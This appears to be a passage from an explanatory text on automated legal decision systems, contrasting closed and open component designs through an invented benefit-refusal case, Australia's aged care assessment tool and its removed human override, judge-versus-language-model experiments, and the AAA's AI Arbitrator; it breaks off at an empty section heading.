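# Automated legal decision systems: closed and component designs, human oversight and the right to contest

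## The steps of a legal decision and the two senses of a closed system

An automated legal decision is one that changes a person's legal rights or entitlements and is produced wholly or partly by software. Benefit agencies, tax offices, courts and arbitral institutions (private bodies that settle disputes when the parties agree to it) all use such software, but they give it very different shares of the work. A program may issue the decision itself, recommend one to an official, summarise the file, identify the relevant law, or fetch and compare data that someone later uses to find the facts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian federal agencies, *Automated Decision Making* (2025), treats all of these as automated systems.

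*Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*, from Government News, reports that Australian government agencies have made automated decisions since 2001, and that 275 public bodies in New South Wales alone, 77 of them in local government, reported using such systems in 2023. In *Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals*, Conticelli (2026) notes that Italian administrative courts have clearly accepted automated decisions by public authorities. Much of the debate is therefore about how to build these systems, and in particular about who can notice and correct a mistake.

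### One refused claim, step by step

Officials had guidance on making sound decisions before software was involved. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Good decisions*, a handbook for public officials in that Australian state, covers the process from checking that they have the power to decide to writing the reasons. The main steps are collecting evidence, finding facts, choosing and interpreting the legal rule, applying it, and giving reasons. If the person affected objects, a review follows.

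In an invented case, Nadia applies for income support under an invented statute that gives the benefit to anyone with an income below 900 euros a month. The statute counts money from work, business or investments as income, but not money that the claimant has to repay. In March Nadia earned 450 euros from cleaning. Her brother paid another 600 euros into her bank account as a loan for overdue rent, which she promised to repay by the autumn. The agency's software adds the two payments, arrives at 1,050 euros and refuses the claim.

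The evidence was accurate, since both payments did arrive. But a bank record shows only an amount, a date and a payer's name, and the promise to repay is in text messages between Nadia and her brother. The Queensland Ombudsman tells officials to gather all the relevant evidence they reasonably can and, before deciding, to let a person who stands to lose respond to the critical issue. Either step would probably have brought the messages into the file.

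The error occurs at the next step, the finding of facts. Whether Nadia has to pay the 600 euros back is a question of fact, while the statute settles the legal question of whether repayable money counts as income. The software has no step for establishing the fact, so the statute's rule on repayable money is never applied. Instead, the program adds up the incoming payments and passes the total on as "income", on the assumption that all money paid into the account was earned.

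*Legal reasoning and interpretation*, part of COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, describes the justification of a legal decision as a syllogism. The major premise is a legal norm that attaches an effect to certain conditions, the minor premise is a set of facts that meet those conditions, and the conclusion is the effect. Nadia's refusal has a sound norm (no benefit at 900 euros or above) and a valid deduction, but a false minor premise (an income of 1,050 euros), so checking only the arithmetic will not reveal the error. COHUBICOL adds that the syllogism can test whether a norm applies but cannot find the answer, because someone still has to read the norm in light of the facts and the facts in light of the norm. Legal conclusions are also defeasible, meaning that new information, such as the text messages, can overturn a conclusion that was right given what the decision-maker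 knew before.

Nadia then gets a letter whose only stated reason is that her income is above the limit. She knows she earned 450 euros and cannot tell where the rest came from. If the letter had listed the two payments, she would have seen the mistake at once. A reviewer who receives only the total of 1,050 euros will confirm the refusal, but one who can open the bank record and accept the messages as new evidence will reverse it.

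A different mistake could have produced the same letter. If the programmers had misread the statute and written a rule that counts every incoming transfer as income, including loans, the error would lie in the interpretation of the law. The program would then refuse the claim even if a caseworker had established beyond doubt that the transfer was a loan.

Real benefit law raises the same problems. The US Social Security Administration's *Spotlight on Loans* (2026) explains that a valid loan, including one from a relative, does not count as income for Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with little money. But whatever the borrower has not spent by the end of the month counts from the next month towards a limit on savings, which is $2,000 for a single person. To apply these rules correctly, a computer program needs data on whether the money must be repaid and when the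 claimant spent it, and a list of deposits does not show either.

South African courts have heard a case similar to Nadia's. The country's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, and the social security agency checks applicants' bank accounts for incoming money. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* reports that this has often excluded people who occasionally get help from friends or relatives. Campaigners asked the High Court to declare the bank checks invalid to the extent that they could not identify payments that were neither income nor financial assistance, or counted payments within a household twice. Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the campaigners in January 2025. He held that income meant money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments (EWN, *Court rules SASSA's 2023 regulations limiting access to SRD grant unconstitutional*,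 2025). One-off payments and gifts were not to count, according to GroundUp's summary of the ruling in *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The state's appeal suspended the ruling (Daily Maverick, 2026), and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026.

The campaigners also attacked the regulations' definition of income, which included financial support from sources other than employment. Where that definition was the problem, the fault lay at a later step than in Nadia's case. A careful official applying the definition by hand would also have counted a brother's help as income.

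### Coded rules, scores and language models

The oldest of the three kinds of software in use is the rule engine, which applies legal rules, coded as "if these conditions hold, then this follows", to the facts entered. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes two such systems, one for housing and one for unemployment benefits, drawing on a report by the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency. The unemployment system checks whether the applicant meets every condition and then calculates the amount and duration of the payments. Agencies were using coded rules by the early 2000s, and the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg began to automate decisions on social assistance in the mid-2010s. A rule engine would always compare Nadia's total with the 900-euro limit, but it could use only the facts for which someone had created a field.

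A statistical score is a number that a program calculates from patterns in past cases, such as the likelihood that a claim is fraudulent. Illinois used such scores in parole decisions from the 1930s, long before computers calculated them. From 2010, the school district of Houston, Texas, scored its teachers on their pupils' test results, and the next year it cited low scores when it refused to renew more than 200 contracts. A score might mark Nadia's file as suspicious because many earlier claimants with unexplained deposits turned out to be ineligible. That could be a fair reason to look at her file first, but it is not evidence about her brother's loan. Biber quotes a Dutch advisory opinion that The Hague District Court adopted in a 2020 judgment. According to the opinion, some programs predict the outcome of court cases fairly accurately, but they do not do so by considering the merits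 of the case, so they cannot give the legal justification that every individual case requires.

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, which in legal work can mean summaries, legal analysis or draft decisions. In a well-known early example of their use in court, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, quoted answers from ChatGPT in a January 2023 judgment on the cost of a child's therapy. A language model can process material that a rule engine has no field for. Given the text messages, it might well produce the sentence "the claimant received a loan of 600 euros from her brother". It might also produce an equally fluent summary that omits the loan, and an official who reads only the summary cannot tell that anything is missing.

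The law limits what an agency can hand to any of them. Nadia's claim depends on objective criteria, but many statutes require a judgement about whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made "reasonable efforts". The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission Australian federal bills, distinguishes decisions based on objective criteria from those that call for judgement. It directs agencies to get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a power to automate decisions of the second kind. The worry is that a program will apply fixed criteria where Parliament wanted someone to consider the individual case.

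### Two questions that people run together

Critics of these systems often complain of a "black box", a phrase that covers two separate complaints. The first is about how the system is built. An end-to-end system is a single program that goes from the case file to the outcome with no intermediate result that others can inspect, whereas a component system consists of separate steps, each of which passes a stated result to the next. The second complaint is about who can change the outcome. In a closed system, no person can change the outcome before it is issued. For example, assessors could not override the Australian aged care tool when it came into use. An override is an official's power to replace the system's outcome with another. It is one example of a human interface, a defined point at which an official or the affected person can see, supply or change something in the process.

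The answers combine in four ways, and Nadia's claim could pass through any of them.

| | End-to-end system | Component system |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | One program takes in her file and sends the refusal. | One program imports the bank record, a second totals the income, a third applies the 900-euro limit and a fourth sends the refusal. No official or claimant can step in. |
| **Open** | One program takes in her file and proposes a refusal. An official can override it, but has to go back to the file to find out what went wrong. | The same four programs run, but the income total goes first to Nadia, who can dispute the 600 euros, and then to an official, who can correct it before the third program starts. |

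People tend to overlook the closed component system. It looks reassuring on a diagram because it has labelled boxes with a result between each pair, but those results pass from machine to machine. Michigan's unemployment agency seems to have had something like it. Under Governor Rick Snyder, the agency laid off staff and brought in a $46 million fraud detection system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. *Technology and public law* describes the system as programmed to treat any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct and trigger an automatic default finding against the person. However the engineers divided up the code, comparing records, inferring wrongdoing and entering a finding are separate steps, and the agency could have put a person between any two of them.

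Readable rules do not make a system open either. Biber lists the housing and unemployment systems as "black-box" techniques, even though they run on written rules, because they produce results without a clear explanation of how they reached them. A system's engineers can understand it fully while the claimant sees only one line in a letter.

The AI Arbitrator is the counterpart in arbitration to the table's open component system. A human arbitrator reviews the software's draft before it becomes an award. Openness is a matter of degree, though. The official in the table's end-to-end example has full power to override the system but very little information for deciding whether to do so. An agency might also let its officials correct the income total but give Nadia no chance to comment on it.

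A right of appeal does not make a closed system open, because it begins only after the decision has taken effect. In the South African hearing, the state's counsel accepted that out-of-date databases could wrongly exclude applicants, but said those applicants could appeal and have their information corrected, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. He defended speedy checks by saying that the grant was temporary relief, awarded month by month. That also weakens his argument, because a correction next month is of limited help to someone who needs the money for food this month.

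### Four tests for a design

Oversight is an official's ability to see what the system is doing in a case and to change the outcome before it is issued, so a caseworker who can only click "approve" does not really have it. In Nadia's case, a caseworker with oversight would see the 600 euros listed as "income", be able to find out what the payment was, and be allowed to relabel it.

After the decision, an appeal lets the affected person have it reconsidered by someone with power over it, and what the appeal can achieve depends on the extent of that power. In merits review, the reviewer decides the case afresh and can replace the original decision. A court that checks only legality will more often send the case back to the agency, and may have no power to weigh the text messages for itself. Contestability is broader than appeal. It is the affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision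 and have it changed if it is wrong. It depends as much on the reasons given as on the right to appeal, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns agencies that a printout of the outcome is not enough.

If Nadia wins, she gets her money, but the program will keep adding loans to wages for every other claimant until somebody changes it, and those it has already refused will stay refused until somebody looks for them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to plan how they will correct such errors across all affected cases before a system starts, because one design fault can quickly produce a very large number of wrong decisions. Citron observed in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems also combine deciding individual cases with making rules, for which American law has separate procedures. Counting every deposit as income is in effect a general rule, but Nadia encounters it only as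 a decision about her.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for the decision, explain it and bear the legal consequences if it was unlawful. Australian federal practice is to specify an office in the statute. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises that the law should treat the system's decision as that of a nominated person, usually a minister or the head of the agency, which establishes whom Nadia can sue. To explain what happened, the nominated person also needs a decision record, which contains the stored inputs, software version, intermediate results and human actions behind the decision. Without this record, the head of the agency may have to answer for a refusal that nobody in the agency can reconstruct.

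## The closed system, whose outcome no person can change

Officials who can change a program's outcome may do so because they are tired, prejudiced or in a hurry, and two officials can reach opposite results from the same file. Supporters of closed systems want to remove that variation by preventing officials from changing the outcome.

### The reasons for leaving officials no say

The main argument for a closed system is equal treatment. If two women have the same illness, the same income and the same stairs to climb, they should get the same help, whichever office handles their files. A program applies the same rules on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon, and nobody can bribe it. Its designers may have built a prejudice into the rules or the training data, but researchers can look for that by running the program on thousands of invented applicants who differ in only one respect, which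 they can't do with a caseworker.

Speed and cost are two reasons to use a closed system. Once an agency has the facts, a rule engine can apply the rules almost instantly, while every override takes a trained person time to read the file and consider the case. Some agencies also say they decide too many cases, sometimes millions, for anyone to check by hand.

A less familiar argument for a closed system is budgetary. When a parliament fixes the total, extra money for one claimant must come from somebody else, often somebody still on the waiting list. An assessor visiting a client at home sees that person's needs but not those of the people waiting, and may well be generous. Sorting everyone by the same criteria protects the people waiting from that generosity and helps the treasury forecast how many people will be at each funding level.

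All this supports using software. To justify closing the system, its supporters also have to show that letting officials override it would make the results worse overall. It could, if officials used the override mostly for clients who complained loudly or had someone to write good letters for them. Those exceptions would bring back the differences in treatment that the program had removed.

Benjamin Alarie, a tax law professor in Toronto who co-founded a company that sells legal prediction software, predicted a "legal singularity" in *The Path of the Law* (2016), a point at which abundant data and better methods of inference leave practically no uncertainty about how the law applies to a given set of facts. Eugene Volokh proposed in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) assessing a computer judge by its written opinions. He argued that if expert readers find them at least as persuasive as those of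 human judges, it should not matter how the program produced them. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that American constitutional and administrative law gives agencies considerable room to use machine learning. American courts decide whether a procedure is fair by weighing its risk of error and its cost against what the person stands to lose, and an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials could do well on that test.

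These works do not make the full case for closure. Alarie describes where the law may be heading, and Volokh leaves human readers to judge quality. Coglianese and Lehr ask whether agencies may lawfully rely on algorithms, which is a different question from whether the law should forbid officials to correct mistakes they see.

### What language models did with judges' cases

Researchers can measure how consistently a model and a group of judges apply the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent (an earlier ruling on the same point) or departed from it. Comparing the decisions across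 versions shows how much each change affected the outcome.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant did not. In the original experiment, which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran with judges, the portrayal of the defendant had a large effect and precedent had no detectable one. Yet the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics. However, the precedent was weak, so a judge who declined to follow it had not necessarily made a legal error.

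Posner and Saran's newer paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a road accident case. As Lawtee describes it in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a driver gives a friend a lift, there is a crash, and the friend is hurt. The legal question was which state's law governed the claim. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law took the form of a rule or a standard. A rule decides the question by one fact, such as where the crash happened, whereas a standard tells the judge to weigh several connections between the dispute and each state. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so only about half the time. The judges did somewhat better with the rule than with the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

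A perfect score is impressive, but it comes from variations on a single scenario, marked against the researchers' view of the correct answer. That view is fairly reliable where a rule makes the outcome depend on one fact. Under a standard, the correct answer is a matter of judgement, so some of the judges' "errors" may be disagreements with the researchers.

Sentencing has no correct answer, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. It reports that every model tested came closer to that average than the judges did. This is good evidence that judges' sentences vary, but weaker evidence that the models are accurate. Anyone who always imposed the average sentence would get a perfect score, and if the judges as a group are too harsh, a model close to their average is too harsh as well.

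Some judges and scholars want to use language models to interpret the law too, as evidence of what a statute's words mean to ordinary people. They think this would leave less room for a judge's personal preferences. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call such claims of objectivity false promises. Somebody still has to choose the model and word the question, and different choices may produce different meanings.

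Even if GPT-5 follows the law more strictly than judges do, it may not be the better judge. According to a Washington Post column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the war crimes result could show either that human judges are fallible or that they are wiser. The case for fallibility is strong. Portraying a defendant as likeable had no bearing on the legal issue, so if it influenced the judges, two defendants in the same legal position could get different results. Neither could have found out why, because the written reasons didn't mention the portrayal.

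The people who write rules cannot foresee every case, and a judge troubled by a harsh result may have noticed something they overlooked. Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support judges and that replacing them would lose something of value. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said that language models were unlikely to take over from human judges any time soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Whether a person should be able to change the outcome depends largely on how often a judge's discomfort comes from a real defect in the rule rather than from sympathy for a likeable party. The experiments cannot settle that, because their designers made sympathy legally irrelevant.

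The two experiments also leave out much of what goes wrong in a benefits office. The judges and the models received facts that were already established, whereas Nadia lost her income support because nobody had established whether her brother's money was a loan. Both experiments compared a model alone with judges alone. Neither included an open system, in which a judge reads the model's draft and can reject it, so the results are little help in deciding whether to abolish the override.

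### How the aged care tool works

Australia has used a closed system since 1 November 2025 in its Support at Home programme, which subsidises services such as cleaning, gardening and preparing food so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

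The process starts when a trained assessor visits or telephones the applicant and collects details of their health, mobility and circumstances, as Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The assessor enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a structured digital questionnaire. The IAT combines 11 instruments covering physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an April 2026 analysis in Hindustan Times.

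An algorithm then converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. A separate algorithm sets the priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls the funding algorithm "rules-based", so it resembles a rule engine more than a language model.

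The tool is therefore a closed component system. The assessor supplies the answers but cannot replace the resulting eligibility, funding or priority decision, even if it seems clinically wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) notes that assessors still help prepare the support plan and approve some services, within the limits set by the computed result.

To test whether such a tool works, researchers would ideally assess a large number of people, record what care they later needed, and check whether that care led to good results. According to Hindustan Times, there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Experts instead estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. Each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the tool combines them. A result that is one level too low costs the person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

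Liao reports that early guidance from the federal health department promised assessors an override, which the department removed before the tool went live. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an internal email of 14 October 2025, marked highly important and headed "Dot points on override". Officials were thus still settling what to say about the override less than three weeks before the tool went live. It later emerged at a Senate hearing that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

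### Requests for review and the Ombudsman's report

People who disagree with a classification can ask for an internal review. Liao counts 989 such requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in the 2024–25 financial year under the old assessment system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. It confirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. Those figures add up to 541, and Liao does not explain the other 65.

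Reviewers changed the outcome in 59 per cent of the 224 cases in which they either confirmed or changed it. This high proportion is not the tool's error rate, because people seldom ask for a review of a result they are happy with, and a reviewer may also change a result because new information has come in. A low number of requests does not show that the tool makes few mistakes either. Hindustan Times points out that applicants often do not know the reasoning behind their score, and that appealing can be cumbersome and stressful.

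The complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to open an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. The government was still defending the tool. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, had said in March that it was "doing a good job", and he replied that "an algorithm is just a process" when a radio interviewer pressed him on whether a human could override it.

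The department's more substantial defence is that money for aged care is limited and that standardised assessment allocates it consistently and fairly. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department also cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to revise the funding algorithm.

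The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found in a report published on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He said the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that, in his view, the government's public statements gave the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current model. The 22,000 trials do not show that the present algorithm puts people at the right level, though they may well have shown that assessors could use the questions.

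Anderson also found that the public could not tell how an assessor's answers produced a result, and he called the tool a "technological black box". He welcomed the information on the funding algorithm that the department had published on 6 October, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results. If they could, they might check the rules themselves, but they would still need evidence about people's actual care to know whether the rules are right.

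According to UA.News, the department also did not enforce the quality controls in the contracts of the companies that carry out assessments, or verify that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Social Mag reports that it made too little use of complaints to find faults. The royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that miscalculated welfare debts by computer, had recommended plain-language explanations with a way to seek review, and a body to audit automated decisions. The department had not followed either recommendation.

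Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson's view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He wrote that the department did not, and perhaps still does not, understand key parts of the legal framework it created.

The investigation's findings concern law, administration and public trust. According to EconoTimes, it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how many people had received a wrong one. In Orange City Life's summary, Anderson says that many outcomes were inappropriate, but his investigation gives no rate. One complaint came from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, and who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Cases like hers show that the tool can produce results that are hard to defend.

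### Equality, speed and the budget in practice

The tool gives the same result whenever assessors enter the same answers. Two people with the same answers may still have different needs if the questionnaire omits what separates them or the algorithm weighs it badly. This happened to people with motor neurone disease, which can destroy the ability to move, speak and breathe within a few years. Their results were consistent but poor, because the tool repeatedly failed to identify fast-deteriorating cases as urgent. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease.

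Supporters of closure can fairly reply that once the fault was known, the government could correct it for everyone with the disease, whereas an override would have helped only those whose assessor noticed the fault and was willing to act. But the correction took seven months, and it came for a disease whose sufferers had attracted public attention. An assessor with an override could have raised the first such patient's priority on the day of the visit, and could do the same for someone with a rare condition for which nobody is campaigning. The agency could still correct the rule afterwards, and a cluster of overrides for one illness would help it find the fault.

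Assessors also keep some discretion in the interview, even when they cannot change the outcome. HelloCare (2026) describes a post in a Facebook group for home care workers in which an assessor admitted to manipulating the answers to get better results for clients. The assessor considered only what the person could do alone, leaving out help from family or friends. This is a single anecdote, and nobody has measured how common the practice is. But an assessor who thinks the result will be too low, and has no power to correct it, has a clear incentive to change the answers that produce it.

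Distorting an answer to change the system's result may be worse for the agency than overriding the result. The agency can require officials to give reasons for overrides, and supervisors can count overrides and compare them between offices. A distorted answer leaves the wrong facts in a file that looks like any other. The client of a scrupulous assessor also gets less than the client of one who distorts answers, although their needs may be identical, and closure was supposed to prevent this inequality.

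The argument about biased officials has a similar limit. Once the answers are in, no assessor can lower a client's classification out of dislike, which is a gain. But experts also used their judgement to estimate how much support each set of answers deserved, and any mistake they made applies to the whole country. Hindustan Times raises the possibility that the algorithm systematically gives less funding than experts would, particularly to people with cognitive, safety or complex care needs. Comparing the algorithm's results with independent expert assessments of the same people could test this.

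Speed is a weak reason to close the system in this case. According to the Australian National Audit Office, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days, not counting assessments in hospital. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help. Removing the override shortens neither wait, because people wait for an assessor before the algorithm runs and for a package after it has run, although writing and checking overrides would take some staff time. An assessor who has just spent an hour with a client knows most of what is needed to judge the result, whereas a reviewer months later has to start from the file. No published figure shows how much the department saved by closing the system, or how much of that it has since spent on reviews.

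The government's best argument for a closed system is the budget. An assessor who raises a client by one level commits the government to at least A$5,300 more a year, and assessors will seldom be as willing to lower a client's level. As an illustration, if assessors raised one in ten of the 390,000 existing packages by one level, it would cost between A$207 million and A$780 million a year. With a fixed total budget, that would leave fewer packages for the people still waiting.

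In the last financial year, though, the government underspent by A$1.4 billion, according to figures that crossbench MP Rebekha Sharkie presented in parliament. Rae blamed providers who had been slower than expected to meet the demand for packages. If he is right, a shortage of care workers and services limited help that year more than a shortage of money did. The budget argument still holds, because one year's unspent funds cannot pay for a permanent rise in costs, but the underspend weakens the claim that the override had to be removed for lack of money.

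Limiting what a level pays is also different from putting people at the wrong level. Parliament can reduce the amount for level 6, or release fewer packages, and then answer to voters for doing so. If the algorithm puts someone with level 6 needs at level 4, the state saves money without anybody having decided that people with those needs should get less. Instead of banning overrides completely, a government worried about generous assessors could require written reasons, have a second clinician approve each increase, or cap the total cost of overrides.

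### Attempts to bring back the override

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill in 2026 that would let qualified assessors change the tool's result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. According to HelloCare, the bill would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* says the new power is for cases where the tool has under-identified a person's needs or priority. If assessors could only correct results in that direction, every change to a funding level would increase spending, which would help explain the government's resistance. Ageing Australia, the providers' association, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results.

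The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill, co-sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock, passed the Senate on 2 July 2026. It then stalled. The governing Labor Party moved to shut down debate on it, according to Aged Care Insite.

A Senate committee has since taken the same side. Its interim report on Support at Home makes 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments. Head Topics reports that senators thought the tools often underestimated people's needs and created artificial scarcity. Labor's committee members reserved their position until the final report. The committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027.

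The government has preferred to add reviews around the tool. It introduced an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding does not seem to match a person's needs. Liao explains that assessors can change the system's inputs under this pathway, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people challenge decisions, called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and clear routes of appeal. Anderson doubted that referring mistaken decisions to the department would be enough.

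He recommended a law that would let the officials who make assessment decisions replace a result with their own decision if it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower pathway. Ministers were more conciliatory than in March, acknowledging that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and promising to consider the report carefully.

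On 16 October 2026, ten days before the report came out, the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. This route could help people whom the tool has placed at the wrong level. But if the review comes only after the decision, the system stays closed, as it does with an appeal, and someone whose condition is getting worse every week still has to wait. The government has also ordered an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due to be published in the first half of 2027. That review could examine how often the algorithm gets the level wrong, which the Ombudsman did not examine.

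## A system of separate components with people between them

Australia's aged care assessors supply the answers at the start and read the result at the end, but have no control over the steps in between. An open component system pauses between some of its steps so that an official or the affected person can change a result before the next step uses it.

### What each step hands on

Nadia lost her income support because a program counted her brother's 600-euro loan as income. If the agency rebuilt its software as an open component system, her claim might go through these five steps.

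| Step | What it receives | What it hands on | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | Her claim form and bank record | A list of payments with date, amount and payer | Nadia can add documents |
| Find the facts | The list and the documents | A label for each payment (wages, loan, gift or unknown) and the evidence for it | Nadia can dispute a label, and a caseworker settles the dispute |
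| Choose the rule | The labels and the statute | Whether money with each label counts as income | The agency's lawyers, for all claims at once |
| Apply the rule | The labelled payments and the rule | Countable income of 450 euros, below the limit of 900 | A caseworker can override the result |
| Give reasons | All the earlier results | A letter that lists the payments and how the agency treated them | A caseworker reads the letter before it goes out |

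The original program had no way to record that nobody had established what the 600 euros were, so it passed on a guess as though it were a fact. If a step can pass on the label "unknown" instead, the system has a reason to stop and request the missing information.

People at different points should have different powers. Nadia knows about the loan, so she is the right person to dispute the label, but a caseworker has to decide whether her text messages prove the money was a loan. Neither of them should be able to rewrite the rule on repayable money for a single claim. After a correction, the later steps also have to run again. If the caseworker changes "wages" to "loan" after the fourth program has stored a total of 1,050 euros and those steps don't rerun, the refusal will still go out.

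The agency can also test each step separately. To test the second step, it can take several hundred old bank records for which staff have established what each payment was, and compare the program's labels with theirs. To test the fourth, it can enter correct labels and check the sums. With an end-to-end program, the agency can only compare files with outcomes, and two mistakes may cancel out. For example, a program that counts a loan as wages and misses a wage payment of the same size still produces the right total.

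The agency can also replace one step without changing the others, as long as the new version passes on its results in the form the next step expects. But results in the same form may not mean the same thing. Suppose the old program labelled one payment in ten "unknown" and the new one labels one in a hundred. The new program may be better at recognising loans, or it may just guess more readily. Either way, far fewer claimants will be asked about their payments.

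Every pause delays the decision, because Nadia has to read a message, understand it and reply before a deadline. The agency also has to decide what happens if she doesn't reply. It could limit the delay by asking only about payments that would turn an approval into a refusal, as the 600 euros did.

### The AI Arbitrator, from filing to award

The AI Arbitrator, which the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched in November 2025, is a working system of this kind. The AAA administers private arbitrations in the United States and, through its international arm, abroad. Experts quoted by Alvarez & Marsal (2026) say that no major institution had previously backed such a tool with its own rules and reputation. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) notes that the rules of several other leading institutions, including the International Chamber of Commerce, contain no express provisions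 on AI.

Under the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the claimant files a short account of the dispute and pays $2,500, and the other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets a refund, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties' contract commits it to the AAA. If it agrees, both sides accept that the software will make a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and issues as the award. The parties can choose a binding or an advisory award. According to the AAA's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026, a fault in the filing form preselected a binding award until recently, and users now have to make the choice themselves.

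The claimant then submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply, with ten business days for each step. There is no hearing, and neither the software nor the arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions.

The software then extracts the claims and describes each exhibit and legal authority. It asks the parties to check this output ("Did I get it right?" in the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*), and they can edit it. The software then uses the corrected material to generate a fuller summary with the parties' positions, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on that summary, and their comments go to the arbitrator.

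This is a good place for human review because each side knows its own file better than anyone else does and stands to lose money if the summary leaves something out. A party without a lawyer may still miss a legally important omission, because the summary can describe every document accurately and still leave out the argument that would have won the case.

The software also selects which arbitrator on the AAA's national roster will check its work. As a safeguard, arbitrators must disclose anything that might cast doubt on their impartiality, and the AAA replaces an arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias.

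National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes how, before the legal analysis, the arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments and confirms the structure that the software will use. If the list of key issues omits a defence, the arbitrator can add it before the software starts its analysis. The arbitrator can later give feedback on the analysis of each issue.

The software then drafts an award, which may include damages and lawyers' fees, and gives brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it and must finish within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Once the award is signed, the parties have ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator cannot revisit the decision.

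The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. Suppose a roofing contractor claims $40,000 for extra work. If the summary states that the owner never approved the work in writing, the contractor can point to the owner's email approving it. But if the summary is right and the analysis misreads the contract's clause on written approval, only the arbitrator can catch the error.

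In ordinary arbitration the parties don't usually see a draft either, and showing it to them would invite another round of argument. But an ordinary arbitrator's draft comes from the person who weighed the evidence, while here the arbitrator starts from a text that a program wrote, and people don't always check such drafts well. As a compromise, the parties could see the issue analysis without its conclusions, so that the contractor could object to the reading of the clause without learning who was about to win.

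### Faults between the steps

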